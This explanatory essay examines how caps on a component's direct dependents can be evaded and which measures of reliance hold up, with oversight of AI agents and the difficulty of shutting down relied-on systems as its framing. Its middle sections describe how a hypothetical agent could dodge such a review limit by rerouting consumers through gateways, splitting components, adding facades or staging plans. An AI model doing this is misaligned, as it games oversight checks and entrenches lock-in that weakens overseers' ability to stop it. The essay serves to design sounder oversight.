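# How Limits on the Number of Dependents Can Be Evaded, and Which Measures of Reliance Hold Up

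## What a count of dependents measures, and why one would limit it

A dependency exists when one system needs another in order to work. A payroll program that calls a tax-calculation service depends on that service, because if the service stops, payroll stops or goes wrong. Dependencies are common in modern software and in the ways organisations use artificial intelligence. A company's help desk may call a language model that another firm runs, and an AI agent (a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) may set up services that other programs come to rely on.

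Suppose an agent proposes to move thirty internal tools onto a database that it administers. A reviewer would want to know whether people could still undo the move a year later. One proposal is to count the systems that depend on each component the agent runs and flag any component whose count exceeds a set limit. But the count can stay low even when a great many people rely on the component.

### Nodes, arrows and direct fan-in

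A dependency graph shows which systems rely on which. Each node is a component, meaning anything other systems can rely on: a software package, a service, a model, a dataset or an agent. Each arrow runs from a consumer to its supplier. In the payroll case, the arrow runs from payroll to the tax service, which makes payroll a direct dependent of the tax service. The direct fan-in of a component v, written d(v), is the number of arrows that end at v, one for each system that itself calls, imports or contracts for it. A dependent limit flags any component v for which d(v) > k, where k is a fixed number.

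Software engineers have counted dependents for decades. Martin (1994), in *OO Design Quality Metrics*, defined the afferent coupling of a group of classes (units of program code) as the number of outside classes that depend on the group. He used it to estimate how strongly the group would resist change. Similar counts now exist for much of the world's open-source code. The deps.dev project works out everything that each version of a package needs, then inverts the result to list each package's dependents (Wetter, *Enumerating dependents using BigQuery*). It also records each dependent's depth, which is 1 if the dependent relies on the package directly and greater if it does so only through other packages.

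### From dependents to lock-in

Lock-in is a strict form of path dependency. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes it as a past choice that effectively rules out the alternatives. A count of dependents is relevant to lock-in because each dependent makes a component harder to switch off. If someone switches it off, every system that calls it must find a substitute, rewrite its connection, test the result and deal with whatever breaks in the meantime. A person with the authority to stop the component has good reason to do so only when the harm from letting it run exceeds the total work and disruption that stopping it would cause. A fault serious enough to justify stopping a component with three dependents may not justify stopping one with three hundred, which then keeps running even though nobody has lost the right to stop it.

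Martin described the same reluctance in ordinary software projects, where managers stop authorising changes when one change sets off a cascade of others that nobody can predict. Google, in a chapter on retiring its own old systems, adds that the effect on each dependent is also hard to predict. The more users a system has, the more likely it is that some of them rely on behaviour its makers never promised. Before a shutdown, Google's teams often announce planned outages of increasing length, which tend to reveal dependents that nobody knew about.

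Writers on AI risk have applied this argument to the control of AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation may keep both legal authority and physical access and still find intervention difficult because it has no workable alternative. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that controllers who can see that a shutdown is necessary might still hold back because of lost revenue, disrupted services, powerful investors, or reputations staked on the project. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) considers change over time. As an administration automates, its staff may lose the expertise to do the work themselves, so reversal can become harder even if the number of dependents stays the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the most extreme case, in which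 essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse without AI.

The reasoning so far explains the mechanism but not how large the effect is, and a case from 2026 gives some idea of its size. In March the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over limits on military use of its model Claude, and set a six-month phase-out. Until shortly before, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Fortune (2026) quoted an official on the leadership's alarm at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), some users were slow to switch, some staff returned to querying data by hand in Excel, and the head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. *DOD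 poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September, about a week after the six months ran out, that the migration was close to complete.

So the order held, although dependence made it slow and costly to carry out. The move took roughly half the time the contractor had feared. One reason may be that substitutes existed. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) summarises the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 theory, in which one party's power over another rises with the other's dependence and falls with the other's alternatives. A count of dependents does not measure alternatives. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related practical point that independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions make an interruption less disruptive. A high fan-in is therefore a sign that lock-in may be forming,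 but a reviewer still has to ask what the dependents would do if the component went away.

### The case for a plain count

The number of dependents is a crude sign of reliance, used mostly because counting them takes almost no effort. rOpenSci's *How to Assess Usage of your Package* (2025) shows maintainers of packages for R, a statistics language, how to count their packages' dependents, and Wetter's query for the direct dependents of a widely used library is only a few lines long. GitHub's *About the dependency graph* describes a graph that the code-hosting site builds automatically from the files in which each project lists what it needs.

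An overseer can also count dependents without knowing the wider network, using only the arrows that arrive at the component. A list of the accounts that call an online service is enough, as is a list of a commercial supplier's contracts. The count is also hard to dispute because each unit is a named system, so anyone who contests a figure of 31 has to say which of the 31 does not use the component. With a weighted score or a forecast of damage, people can argue about the weights or the forecast. Several laws set thresholds on numbers of users, presumably for similar reasons.

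A reviewer can also enforce a limit on dependents before a change is made. If a plan would connect thirty tools to a component, the reviewer can work out the resulting count, compare it with the limit, and refuse the plan. GitHub already adds a dependency review to pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that await approval. That review looks for known vulnerabilities, but a check on fan-in could run at the same stage.

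The published counts are incomplete. GitHub lists only public projects as dependents, and the deps.dev data omit closed-source software, so a package that anyone may copy can have far more dependents than these sources count. This matters less for a service that an agent runs, since every direct caller has to contact the service, which can log the call.

The choice of limit is harder to justify. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 25 to 40, and a high fan-in is often a sign of good work. Martin considered heavy dependence on a component desirable if the component was unlikely to change and easy to extend. He also warned that "a metric is not a god" and said he would deeply regret it if anyone made all their designs conform to his metrics. On this view, a limit on dependents makes most sense as a trigger for human review, with no presumption that whatever it flags is harmful.

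### Fan-in and total reliance

An overseer wants to know how much would be at stake if the component changed or disappeared, and fan-in is a proxy for that. An end consumer is a system or organisation at the end of a chain of dependencies. A controller is the person, organisation or AI system that can change or withdraw a component, and its controlled set is everything it can change or withdraw. Total reliance is how much end consumers depend on a controlled set, by any path.

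Direct fan-in counts only the immediate dependents of a single component, and it counts them all equally. If each node in the graph is an organisation, the Pentagon and a florist that uses a chatbot each add one to Anthropic's fan-in. Google's chapter gives the hypothetical example of an obsolete system whose last remaining user is a piece of infrastructure that the whole company depends on. The system's fan-in is 1, but the team responsible for that infrastructure can in effect veto the shutdown.

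Even a single customer can become deeply dependent on a supplier. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how an organisation that produces its software with AI agents can become tied to one supplier through proprietary interfaces, stored context, adapted workflows and the skills of its staff.

The two quantities agree in the simplest kind of network, where a controller runs one component, every end consumer calls it directly, and the consumers matter about equally. The fan-in then equals the number of end consumers, so limiting one limits the other. They diverge when the layout changes, and engineers often change layouts for reasons unrelated to oversight.

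Martin's own teaching example is a program called Copy, which reads characters from a keyboard and sends them to a printer. In the first version, Copy calls the printer module directly, so the module has a fan-in of 1. To let Copy serve other devices without modification, Martin recommends putting an abstract "Writer" between them, which specifies what any output device must do. Copy and the printer module then both depend on Writer, and the printer module's fan-in from Copy drops to zero. When the program runs, the characters still go through the printer module, and nothing prints if that module fails.

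Someone who wanted to hide reliance on the printer module might produce the same graph. The graph doesn't show motive, so a measure based on it alone cannot distinguish evasion from tidy design. Estimating lock-in doesn't require that distinction, because the consumers are equally exposed in both cases. Motive matters for how an overseer responds and for how often such layouts will appear once a limit is in force.

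### A component with 100 consumers

Suppose an agent runs a component X, which serves 100 end consumers, and a dependent limit flags any component with more than 25 direct dependents. If all 100 call X directly, its fan-in is 100, four times the limit, and the rule flags it. X could escape the flag, with all 100 consumers still relying on it or on its replacements, by any of these routes:

- The consumers reach X through a small number of intermediaries, components that stand between them and X, and only the intermediaries count as its direct dependents.
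- The agent splits X into several components under its own control, each with no more than 25 direct dependents.
- X sits upstream of a single widely used component, which has the 100 consumers as its own dependents and is itself the only direct dependent of X.

### Why a good measure can fail once it becomes a limit

Before anyone sets a limit, fan-in may track total reliance fairly well. A limit gives whoever runs X a reason to care about the count itself, which can make the count a worse measure of reliance. This general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control.

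*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G(s), where s is the state of the system, but can act only on a proxy M(s). The regulator permits the states in which M(s) ≥ c. For a limit of 25 dependents, the goal is low total reliance, the proxy is the negative of the fan-in, and c is −25.

They distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail to track its goal. Regressional failure occurs because the proxy contains noise, so choosing components for their low fan-in also selects those whose fan-in happens to understate the reliance on them. Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a system into unusual conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Causal failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. For instance, if an overseer orders every team to send its calls through one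 shared gateway, the fan-in of everything behind the gateway will fall, with no change in who relies on what.

The adversarial variant involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of it the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In their model, the regulator's incentive adds the metric, M, to the agent's existing goal, G, so the agent now pursues G + M. The agent then finds and changes Y, another cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric.

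For a limit on dependents, Y is the layout of the graph between X and its consumers. As long as developers arranged systems for convenience, the layout varied for reasons unrelated to any limit. Once approval depends on a fan-in of 25 or less, an agent tasked with getting its plan approved can change the layout while keeping all 100 consumers. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to the overseer or seek power to do this. Experiments are needed to find out how readily AI agents do it.

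The resulting errors also tend, more than those of ordinary engineering, to affect the components that the limit exists to catch. The owner of a component with ten dependents has no reason to rearrange anything, but the owner of one with a hundred does. The size of the errors matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the damage from optimising a proxy depends heavily on how likely very large gaps between the proxy and the goal are. Direct fan-in does not bound that gap, since a component with one direct dependent may have a hundred end consumers behind it, or a million.

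## Reliance that passes through other components

An indirect dependent of a component X relies on X only through one or more intermediaries. In the graph, a path of arrows leads from the dependent to X, but no single arrow joins the two, so the dependent isn't counted in X's direct fan-in. Software developers often say "transitive" instead of "indirect".

Indirect reliance can arise through rerouting or inheritance. Rerouting moves existing consumers behind an intermediary, so X's fan-in falls even though those consumers still rely on it. Inheritance happens when a component that already has many users starts to depend on X. All those users then rely on X, and so does anyone who adopts the component later, but X gains only one direct dependent.

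### Rerouting consumers through a gateway

Component X from the earlier example has 100 direct dependents and a limit of 25. A gateway is a program that receives requests from many callers and passes them on to a service. If the 100 dependents send their requests to a gateway instead, X has one direct dependent and the gateway has 100.

Whether this arrangement passes depends on which components the limit covers. If it covers only the components that the agent runs, and another firm runs the gateway, X passes with a fan-in of 1 and nobody counts the gateway's dependents. If it covers every component, the gateway exceeds it. But with ten gateways serving ten consumers each, X and every gateway would have a fan-in of 10 and pass.

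The same arithmetic works for any limit L (the k of the earlier definition). Let the depth d be the number of arrows between each end consumer and X. At depth 1, the consumers call X directly, so there can be at most L of them. At depth 2, X has at most L intermediaries, each with at most L consumers, for a maximum of L² consumers. Each further layer multiplies the maximum by L, so a network in which no component exceeds the limit can connect up to L^d end consumers to X.

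| Depth | Most end consumers under a limit of 25 | Intermediaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 625 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 650 |
| 4 | 390,625 | 16,275 |

A stricter limit may help only a little, because extra layers of components can make up for it. With a limit of L dependents per component, the depth needed to connect N consumers is log N / log L, rounded up. For a million consumers, that is five under a limit of 25, six under a limit of 10 and nine under a limit of 5. A limit above 1 caps total reliance only if something also restricts depth.

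Real networks fall well short of L^d, because consumers share suppliers and few components have exactly L dependents. Each extra layer also adds delay and another thing that can break. Setting up 650 intermediaries only to get past a reviewer would be conspicuous, but 100 consumers need only a handful of gateways, which would look like ordinary engineering.

### Why engineers use intermediaries

Most gateways are set up for reasons unrelated to limits on dependents. A company may put one in front of a language model to check who is calling, to cap spending, or to be able to change models without rewriting every program that uses them. Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020) acknowledge in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* that outside providers give small websites a capacity and quality of service that they could not afford on their own.

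Programmers also share layers of software for an ordinary reason, which is to avoid writing the same function again. Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, suggest that they do this most in languages with little built in. JavaScript's designers kept its standard library small on purpose, so even basic functions come from packages. Developers using Rust, then a young language, seem to have started with small packages, each adding a little to the one below.

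As with Martin's Copy program, a reviewer cannot distinguish these cases from evasion using the graph alone. That takes other evidence of intent, such as whether the gateway was added just after a reviewer turned down a plan, or whether it does anything besides pass requests along. Even that evidence may be inconclusive, because a useful gateway can also be a convenient way to get under a limit.

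A gateway can even reduce lock-in. If X fails, 100 direct dependents must each rewrite a connection, whereas if they connect through a gateway, its operator may be able to switch them all to a substitute with one change. In that case, the drop in X's fan-in from 100 to 1 reflects the fact that X has become easier to leave. This requires that a substitute exists, that the gateway can translate requests for it, and that the gateway's operator is free to act against the wishes of X's controller. The consumers also now depend on the gateway, which may be as hard to leave as X was. An overseer therefore has to examine the gateway to tell whether a low fan-in means less lock-in.

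### Inheriting the users of a popular component

Suppose instead that X is a new package for handling dates, with no users, and that P is a scheduling program with 100 end consumers. P's maintainers add X to the file that lists what P needs. X's fan-in goes from 0 to 1, and the number of end consumers who rely on it goes from 0 to 100. If P gains another 50 consumers, X gains them too, but its fan-in stays at 1. None of the 150 consumers made any decision about X, and most have probably never heard of it.

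A limit that covered every component would flag P, which has more than 25 dependents. But reviewers may have approved P long ago as a well-known product, and a review of P need not cover what P relies on. If an outside firm runs P, the limit may not apply to P.

Decan and colleagues found a clear case in CPAN, the Perl package collection. In July and August 2015, a widely used package called ExtUtils-MakeMaker relied, directly or through others, on 11 additional packages. More than 16,000 packages relied on MakeMaker, so they came to rely on those 11 too. When MakeMaker's list of requirements changed back, the extra reliance disappeared.

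Inherited reliance on X can end as quickly as it began, because a single maintainer of P can remove X for everyone downstream. It creates lock-in only if P has since come to need something that only X provides, or if P's maintainers don't want to drop X.

A package also gains indirect dependents when a package that relies on it gains new users. Starting in early 2016, Newtonsoft.Json, a package for Microsoft's .NET platform, gained more than 1,700 direct and 2,100 indirect dependents within a few months. It relied on 30 other packages, directly or indirectly, so those 30 gained the same dependents (except for any they already had), although none of the new dependents needed to list them as dependencies.

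### The gap on the web

Loading a website usually involves three services that its owner often buys from other firms. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. A certificate authority (CA) issues the certificate that proves a site's identity, and runs servers that browsers can use to check whether the certificate is still valid. A content delivery network (CDN) stores copies of a site's pages on servers in many places so that the pages load faster. The firms that provide these services also buy them from one another.

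In October 2016, attackers exposed some of these links when they used Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, to flood the DNS provider Dyn with traffic. Twitter, which used Dyn directly, went down for a few hours. Pinterest also went down, because it used the CDN Fastly, which used Dyn. A count of Dyn's direct dependents includes Fastly only once, no matter how many sites rely on it. In a later presentation, Kashaf and colleagues put the total number of affected domains at 178,000.

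Their 2020 paper measured how common such links were. They took the 100,000 most popular websites in the January 2020 ranking by Alexa, a web-traffic company, and identified which DNS, CDN and CA providers each site used and whether it had a backup. They did the same for the 86 CDNs and 59 CAs those sites used. They also compared how the sites on a December 2016 list were set up in 2016 and in 2020, to see what had changed since the Dyn attack.

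One difficulty was distinguishing outside suppliers from a company's own services that run under another name. YouTube's name servers have addresses ending in google.com, so a simple comparison of names would treat Google as an outside supplier to YouTube. Kashaf and colleagues combined several kinds of record to avoid such mistakes, and a hand check of 100 randomly chosen sites found no errors. They left out sites whose suppliers they could not classify, which removed 18% of the sample from the DNS analysis.

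They defined two measures, concentration and impact. A provider's concentration is its reach on the web: the number of websites that depend on it directly or indirectly, counting each site once however many paths lead to the provider. If 100 websites use Dyn directly and another 50 use it indirectly, Dyn's concentration is 150. A provider's impact counts only the sites with a critical dependency on it, where no link on the path from the site to the provider has a backup. If 20 of Dyn's direct users keep a second DNS provider, they count towards its concentration but not its impact.

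The table gives the concentration of four providers in January 2020, as a share of the 100,000 sites. The last column adds the sites that reach the provider through a certificate authority.

| Provider | Service | Main intermediary | Direct only | Direct and through CAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNSMadeEasy | DNS | DigiCert | 2% | 27% |
| Incapsula | CDN | DigiCert | 1% | 27% |
| StackPath | CDN | Sectigo | 2% | 16% |
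| Cloudflare | CDN | Let's Encrypt | 7% | 30% |

DNSMadeEasy's impact rose from 1% of sites to 25% when indirect reliance was counted, which gives the paper its headline figure of up to 25 times amplification. The increase came from a single customer, DigiCert, the largest certificate authority, which served 32% of the sites and relied on DNSMadeEasy alone for its DNS. The multiplier is approximate because the 1% is rounded and could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. The later presentation gives about 23.

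Direct counts also ranked the providers incorrectly. Cloudflare's CDN had seven times as many direct users as Incapsula's, but their totals were almost the same once sites that relied on them through certificate authorities were included. Indirect reliance tends to multiply the count most for providers with few direct users, and those are the first providers that a limit on direct dependents misses.

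When Kashaf and colleagues added the links from certificate authorities to DNS providers, the share of sites critically dependent on three DNS providers rose from 40% to 72%. Adding the links from CDNs to DNS providers changed almost nothing, because the biggest CDNs ran their own DNS. Fifteen of the 86 CDNs did depend critically on an outside DNS provider, but they served only 1.5% of the sites that used a CDN. The reliance a supplier inherits therefore depends more on whether it serves a very large intermediary than on how many intermediaries it serves.

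Some sites that ran a service in-house still depended on an outside provider through it. Twitter and Airbnb were among 290 sites whose own CDN relied on an outside DNS provider. Microsoft ran its own certificate authority, which used an outside CDN.

DigiCert had a backup for its DNS in 2016 but had given it up by 2020, which left around a quarter of the sites critically dependent on one DNS company without any action by their owners. Nine other certificate authorities reduced their dependence by replacing a single outside DNS provider with their own DNS. Among the websites themselves, critical dependence on outside DNS providers rose by 4.7 percentage points, despite the publicity around the Dyn attack.

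These percentages are probably higher than the share of sites that would go offline. Kashaf and colleagues treated a site as critically dependent on its certificate authority if browsers had to check with the authority's servers that the certificate was still valid. But many browsers load the page anyway when the servers don't respond, which engineers call soft-fail. An incorrect response does more harm than no response. In October 2016 the certificate authority GlobalSign mistakenly reported valid certificates as revoked, and sites including Dropbox and the Guardian had trouble for more than a week because computers had stored the incorrect responses. A controller who can alter such a service therefore has more power over the sites that depend on it than one who can only switch it off.

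The study also covered only home pages, viewed from one location on the US East Coast. It does not show a large provider escaping a low limit, since one per cent of 100,000 sites is 1,000 direct dependents, far more than a limit of 25 allows. The study is useful because it shows how wide the gap can get in a network that nobody designed to hide anything.

Newer studies address some of the same questions. Kumar, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World*, measured 15,774 sites from inside 50 countries and found that the share depending on an outside DNS, CDN or CA provider ranged from 15% to 80%, so measurements from one American location can mislead. Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*, covered 150 countries, but they appear to treat hosting, DNS and certificates as separate layers,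 without following chains from one to the next. The January 2020 snapshot therefore still seems to provide the latest web-wide figure for amplification.

*Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) reports that certificate authorities increasingly send their validity checks through CDNs for speed, and that one CDN, Akamai, delivered 62% of all responses. This more recent figure is a share of responses, so it can't be compared with the 2020 shares of websites. The paper also describes a long decline of the online checking system, which is another reason not to assume the 2020 percentages describe the web in 2026.

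Customers often cannot see which companies their suppliers depend on. *Analysis of DNS Dependencies and their Security Implications in Australia* (2024) gives the example of a local council's website that does not use Akamai but could still suffer from an Akamai outage, because its provider, Optus, depends on Akamai. A backup supplier may not help if it relies on the same company as the main one. *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) points out that a site may pay two CDNs without knowing that both rely on the same cloud company for storage or for checking logins. The site looks well protected, but both CDNs fail if the cloud company does. After the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025, the security chief of the software firm Druva described "a cascading dependency of vendors on each other" in Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency*.

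### The gap in software packages

Packages are easier to study than online services because each one comes with a list of its dependencies. Decan and colleagues used these lists to reconstruct the dependency networks of seven collections, which together held more than 830,000 packages. Each collection serves one programming language or platform. Their main results describe the networks as they were in January 2017.

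Most packages depended directly on few others but indirectly on many. In npm, the main collection for JavaScript, packages with any dependencies had a median of two direct dependencies and 21 in total. Among npm packages that used others but had no dependents of their own, more than half had dependency chains at least five deep. With a limit of 25 direct dependents per component, a depth of five would allow nearly ten million consumers. Ordinary development had already produced chains this deep, so nobody would have to build an elaborate structure to exploit depth.

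The gap could be even larger from the supplier's side. The npm package co had 2,507 direct dependents and 51,497 indirect ones, so counting only direct dependents missed about 95% of the total. More than half of the indirect dependents were at a depth of five or more, so checking co's direct dependents and then their dependents would still have missed most of the packages that relied on it.

The best-known demonstration of such reliance came in March 2016, when left-pad, a package of a few lines of code, disappeared from npm. Its removal broke more than 5,000 packages that depended on it directly or indirectly, over 2% of all npm packages at the time. Some of their maintainers had not known that they used it. The affected projects included Babel, a tool for converting JavaScript code, and the text editor Atom. Npm later stopped authors from removing packages in this way.

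A component that is still available can also cause problems for the components that rely on it. In November 2010, a new version of i18n, a Ruby package, broke ActiveRecord. More than 900 other packages, over 5% of all Ruby packages at the time, relied on ActiveRecord and were therefore exposed to the mistake in i18n.

The left-pad episode showed that many packages could break at once when a component disappeared without warning. It does not prove that tiny packages create severe lock-in, though some people cite it as such. A few lines of code are easy to rewrite, so replacing left-pad took little work compared with the number of packages affected.

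More recent work mostly counts the packages a project depends on, rather than the projects that depend on a package. In the December 2025 preprint *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat studied 50 popular projects from each of ten collections. For each project, he divided the number of indirect dependencies, the packages it needed but did not name, by the number of direct ones. The average ratio was 24.70 for Maven, the main collection for Java, compared with 4.32 for npm. A few extreme projects account for much of Maven's average, and its median ratio was only 4.00.

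These ratios describe how many suppliers a typical consumer has, but an overseer of X wants to know how many consumers one supplier has. Arafat multiplies a package's direct dependents by the average ratio and concludes that a flaw in one Maven package can affect "over 24 times more projects" than its direct count suggests. This extrapolation is shaky. The overall averages must match across a complete network, because the total number of consumer–supplier pairs is the same from either end, but the 50 projects are a small and unusually popular sample. The average ratio of 24.7 also gives a lot of weight to projects with very few direct dependencies. Dividing the sample's average number of indirect dependencies (74.9) by its average number of direct ones (5.4) gives about 14.

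An average is a poor guide to any particular supplier. Decan and colleagues found that between 6% and 17% of the packages with any dependents, depending on the collection, accounted for more than 80% of all direct dependencies. A supplier to one of those few packages may have thousands of indirect dependents, while another with the same fan-in has none. Counting a supplier's indirect dependents requires following the arrows from that supplier.

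Results can differ greatly depending on what is counted. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 Python packages, reports averages of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies, a ratio of about 50. Arafat's average for Python is 1.50. Part of the difference must come from repetition, since *PyPitfall* counts a package again each time it appears in the same project's tree. Counted this way, zope.interface appears about 2.5 million times, more than six times the number of packages in the study, which a count of distinct dependents could not exceed.

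The results for Rust also conflict. Decan and colleagues found that half of the Rust packages with dependencies relied on at least 41 others, though they typically declared only two, whereas Arafat reports a ratio of 0.97 for Rust, one of the lowest of the ten. The state of the language in 2017 may explain some of the difference. Arafat also counts packages needed only for building and testing, which Decan and colleagues excluded, and he sampled the most downloaded packages, which are often ones that other packages build on and that have few dependencies of their own. The studies consistently show that indirect reliance is common, but their results don't yield a single multiplier for estimating total reliance from a direct count.

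### xz Utils

In 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan exploited an upstream position by releasing versions of Xz Utils with a hidden back door. Xz Utils is a free set of data compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One volunteer had maintained it for years, and Jia Tan became a trusted co-maintainer after sending in useful work for more than two years. On some Linux systems, the standard remote login program loaded xz, although the program's developers had not chosen to depend on it.

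Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed in March 2024 that logins were taking slightly longer than they should and traced the delay to xz. By then the altered versions had reached mainly test and early-release editions of Linux, so they did much less harm than they could have.

The xz case differs from the earlier examples of inheritance because xz was already upstream and did not need a new dependent. The change was in who controlled it. The dependency graph looked the same before and after Jia Tan became a maintainer, so any measure calculated from its arrows alone would also have stayed the same, however many layers it followed.

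## Splitting one component into many, and counting by controller

As in the xz case, a dependency graph doesn't show who controls each component. This allows a party to split one component into several that it still controls, so that each has fewer dependents. An overseer who checks components one at a time will find several small suppliers and may not notice that one party runs them all.

An agent that runs component X, which has 100 consumers and a limit of 25, could split it by consumer or by function. The two methods affect the count differently.

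### Copies for separate groups of consumers

Splitting by consumer divides X's consumers among its copies. Five copies with a fan-in of 20 each would pass a limit of 25, as would four copies with a fan-in of 25 each. In general, a component with N consumers needs at least N/L copies to pass a limit of L, so one with a thousand consumers would need 40 under a limit of 25.

Copying a program takes almost no effort, but the copies may need to share data. If thirty tools read and update the same customer records through five copies of a database, the copies will soon hold different records unless another component synchronizes them. Only the five databases depend directly on that component, but all thirty tools rely on it through them.

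Engineers often run several copies of a service for good reasons, such as serving distant regions quickly or stopping one customer's traffic from slowing down another's. If 100 consumers are split evenly across five copies, a breakdown in one copy affects only 20 of them, so splitting can make accidents less serious. But it doesn't protect consumers from the controller, who can change or withdraw five copies about as easily as one.

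Counting each version of a package separately has a similar effect, even if the controller does nothing. If 100 consumers are split evenly across five versions, each version has only 20 dependents, although the same maintainer publishes all five.

### Pieces with separate functions

Splitting by function instead divides the work among components. Suppose X does five jobs and the agent turns each into its own component. If every consumer uses only one job, and the jobs are equally popular, each component has 20 dependents. If every consumer needs all five, each component still has 100, and the limit now flags five components instead of one.

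Between these extremes, the result depends on how many pieces the average consumer uses. Let N be the number of consumers, m the number of pieces and f the average number of pieces that each consumer uses. There are fN arrows, or fN/m per piece on average, and at least one piece must have that many or more. So all the pieces can pass only if fN/m ≤ L, or f/m ≤ L/N. For X, L/N is 25/100, so the average consumer can use no more than a quarter of the pieces. Even then, one unusually popular piece can exceed the limit while the others fall well below it.

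The table compares three ways of counting dependents, assuming that use is spread evenly. The maximum is the highest fan-in of any single piece, the sum adds the fan-ins of all the pieces, and the union counts each distinct consumer once.

| Layout of X | Maximum | Sum | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five copies, each with its own consumers | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Five functions, each consumer needs one | 20 | 100 | 100 |
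| Five functions, each consumer needs two | 40 | 200 | 100 |
| Five functions, each consumer needs all five | 100 | 500 | 100 |

An agent could get even the last layout under the limit by adding facades, components with little code of their own that pass requests on to others. If five facades each serve 20 consumers and call all five pieces, each facade has a fan-in of 20 and each piece has a fan-in of 5, although all 100 consumers still need all five functions.

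Small pieces and facades are both common in ordinary software. Kula, Ouni and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impact of Micro-Packages*, examined 169,964 npm packages from July 2016. They defined a micro-package as one with no more than one function in the file it loads first, and 47% of the packages met this definition. One of them, negative-zero, is four lines long and only checks whether a number is negative zero. About 32% of all packages had no function of their own in that file, and a manual check showed that many of these were facades. The package user-home only calls another package, os-homedir, to find a user's home folder.

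Kula and colleagues found hardly any difference between such tiny packages and others in how they connect to the rest of the network. The effect sizes were 0.09 for direct connections and 0.01 for indirect ones, both below the 0.2 they treated as the threshold for a small effect. It is hard to say more, because the paper sometimes mixes up dependents and dependencies. It also didn't group packages by maintainer, so it shows that tiny packages are common but not how often one person controls many of them.

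### Counting each consumer once

The union stays at 100 in every row of the table because it doesn't depend on how the controller has divided X. To calculate it, an overseer combines the direct dependents of every component in the controlled set into one list, then removes duplicates and any of the controller's own components. The union is the size of (⋃D(v) over all v in C) \ C, where C is the controlled set and D(v) is the set of direct dependents of component v.

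This gives the number of outside systems that would lose something they call directly if the controller withdrew everything at once. A consumer that uses all five pieces is still one system, but the sum counts it five times. The sum partly reflects the work of leaving, since a consumer with five connections may have to rewrite all five. But if the limit applied to the sum, splitting X by function could raise the sum from 100 to 500 without adding any consumers, and a developer could comply by packing everything back into one large program.

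The overseer needs the dependents' names to work out the union, because fan-ins only give its limits. The union is at least as large as the largest fan-in and at most as large as their sum, so five components with 20 dependents each could have anywhere from 20 to 100 distinct dependents between them. The names also have to match across components. If each copy of X gives its customers new account numbers, the same firm may be counted five times and the total will be too high.

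Leaving out the controller's own components also solves the gateway problem when the controller runs the gateways. If the agent runs the ten gateways from the earlier example, the union of dependents over X and the gateways is still 100. If other firms run them, the union contains only the ten gateways, and the overseer misses the consumers behind them unless it also traces indirect dependencies.

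A limit chosen for single components will usually be too low for a whole controlled set. A firm with 50 unrelated services, each with ten dependents, might have a union of 500 dependents, which would put it permanently over a limit of 25. An overseer could set a higher limit for controllers, or count how many systems a proposed action would add to the union. Moving thirty tools onto a database that an agent administers adds thirty, or fewer if some of them already rely on the agent for something else. The overseer would need to keep a running total of these additions, because otherwise the agent could split the move into three plans of ten tools each.

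### Deciding what belongs to one controller

Counting by controller requires the overseer to know which components each controller can change or withdraw. This is seldom recorded in one place, so the overseer has to infer it from signs such as legal ownership, maintainer accounts, signing keys, day-to-day operation, shared model weights and shared hosting.

Legal ownership is relatively easy to check in contracts and company registers, and some laws already forbid companies from splitting a service to stay below a threshold. Ownership is less suitable for judging a single agent, because the agent's owner probably has many systems the agent can't access.

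Accounts are closer to practical control. On npm, whoever first publishes a package becomes its maintainer and can give others the right to publish new versions. But several people can share one account, and one person can open several. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) points to an account called "types", which maintains a very large number of packages and which several Microsoft developers probably share.

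A signing key is a secret that a publisher uses to mark software as genuine, so that users' computers will accept it. Anyone who holds the key can issue updates under the publisher's name, so a shared key is strong evidence of common control. Separate keys or accounts are only weak evidence of separate control, because a publisher can create as many of either as it likes.

The operator, meaning whoever runs the component and holds its administrative passwords, comes closest to the definition of a controller. An AI agent may start other agents and give each its own credentials, but if the operator can stop all of them, their components belong in the operator's controlled set. Shared weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and shared hosting are weaker signs of common control. Two systems can use the same weights without either controlling the other.

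These signs go wrong in three hard cases. In the first, two firms run agents on the same model. Neither can stop the other's agent, so they are separate controllers. But if both call the model over the internet, its provider can change or withdraw it for both, and all of their consumers rely indirectly on that provider. The provider can't do this if each firm runs its own downloaded copy of the weights.

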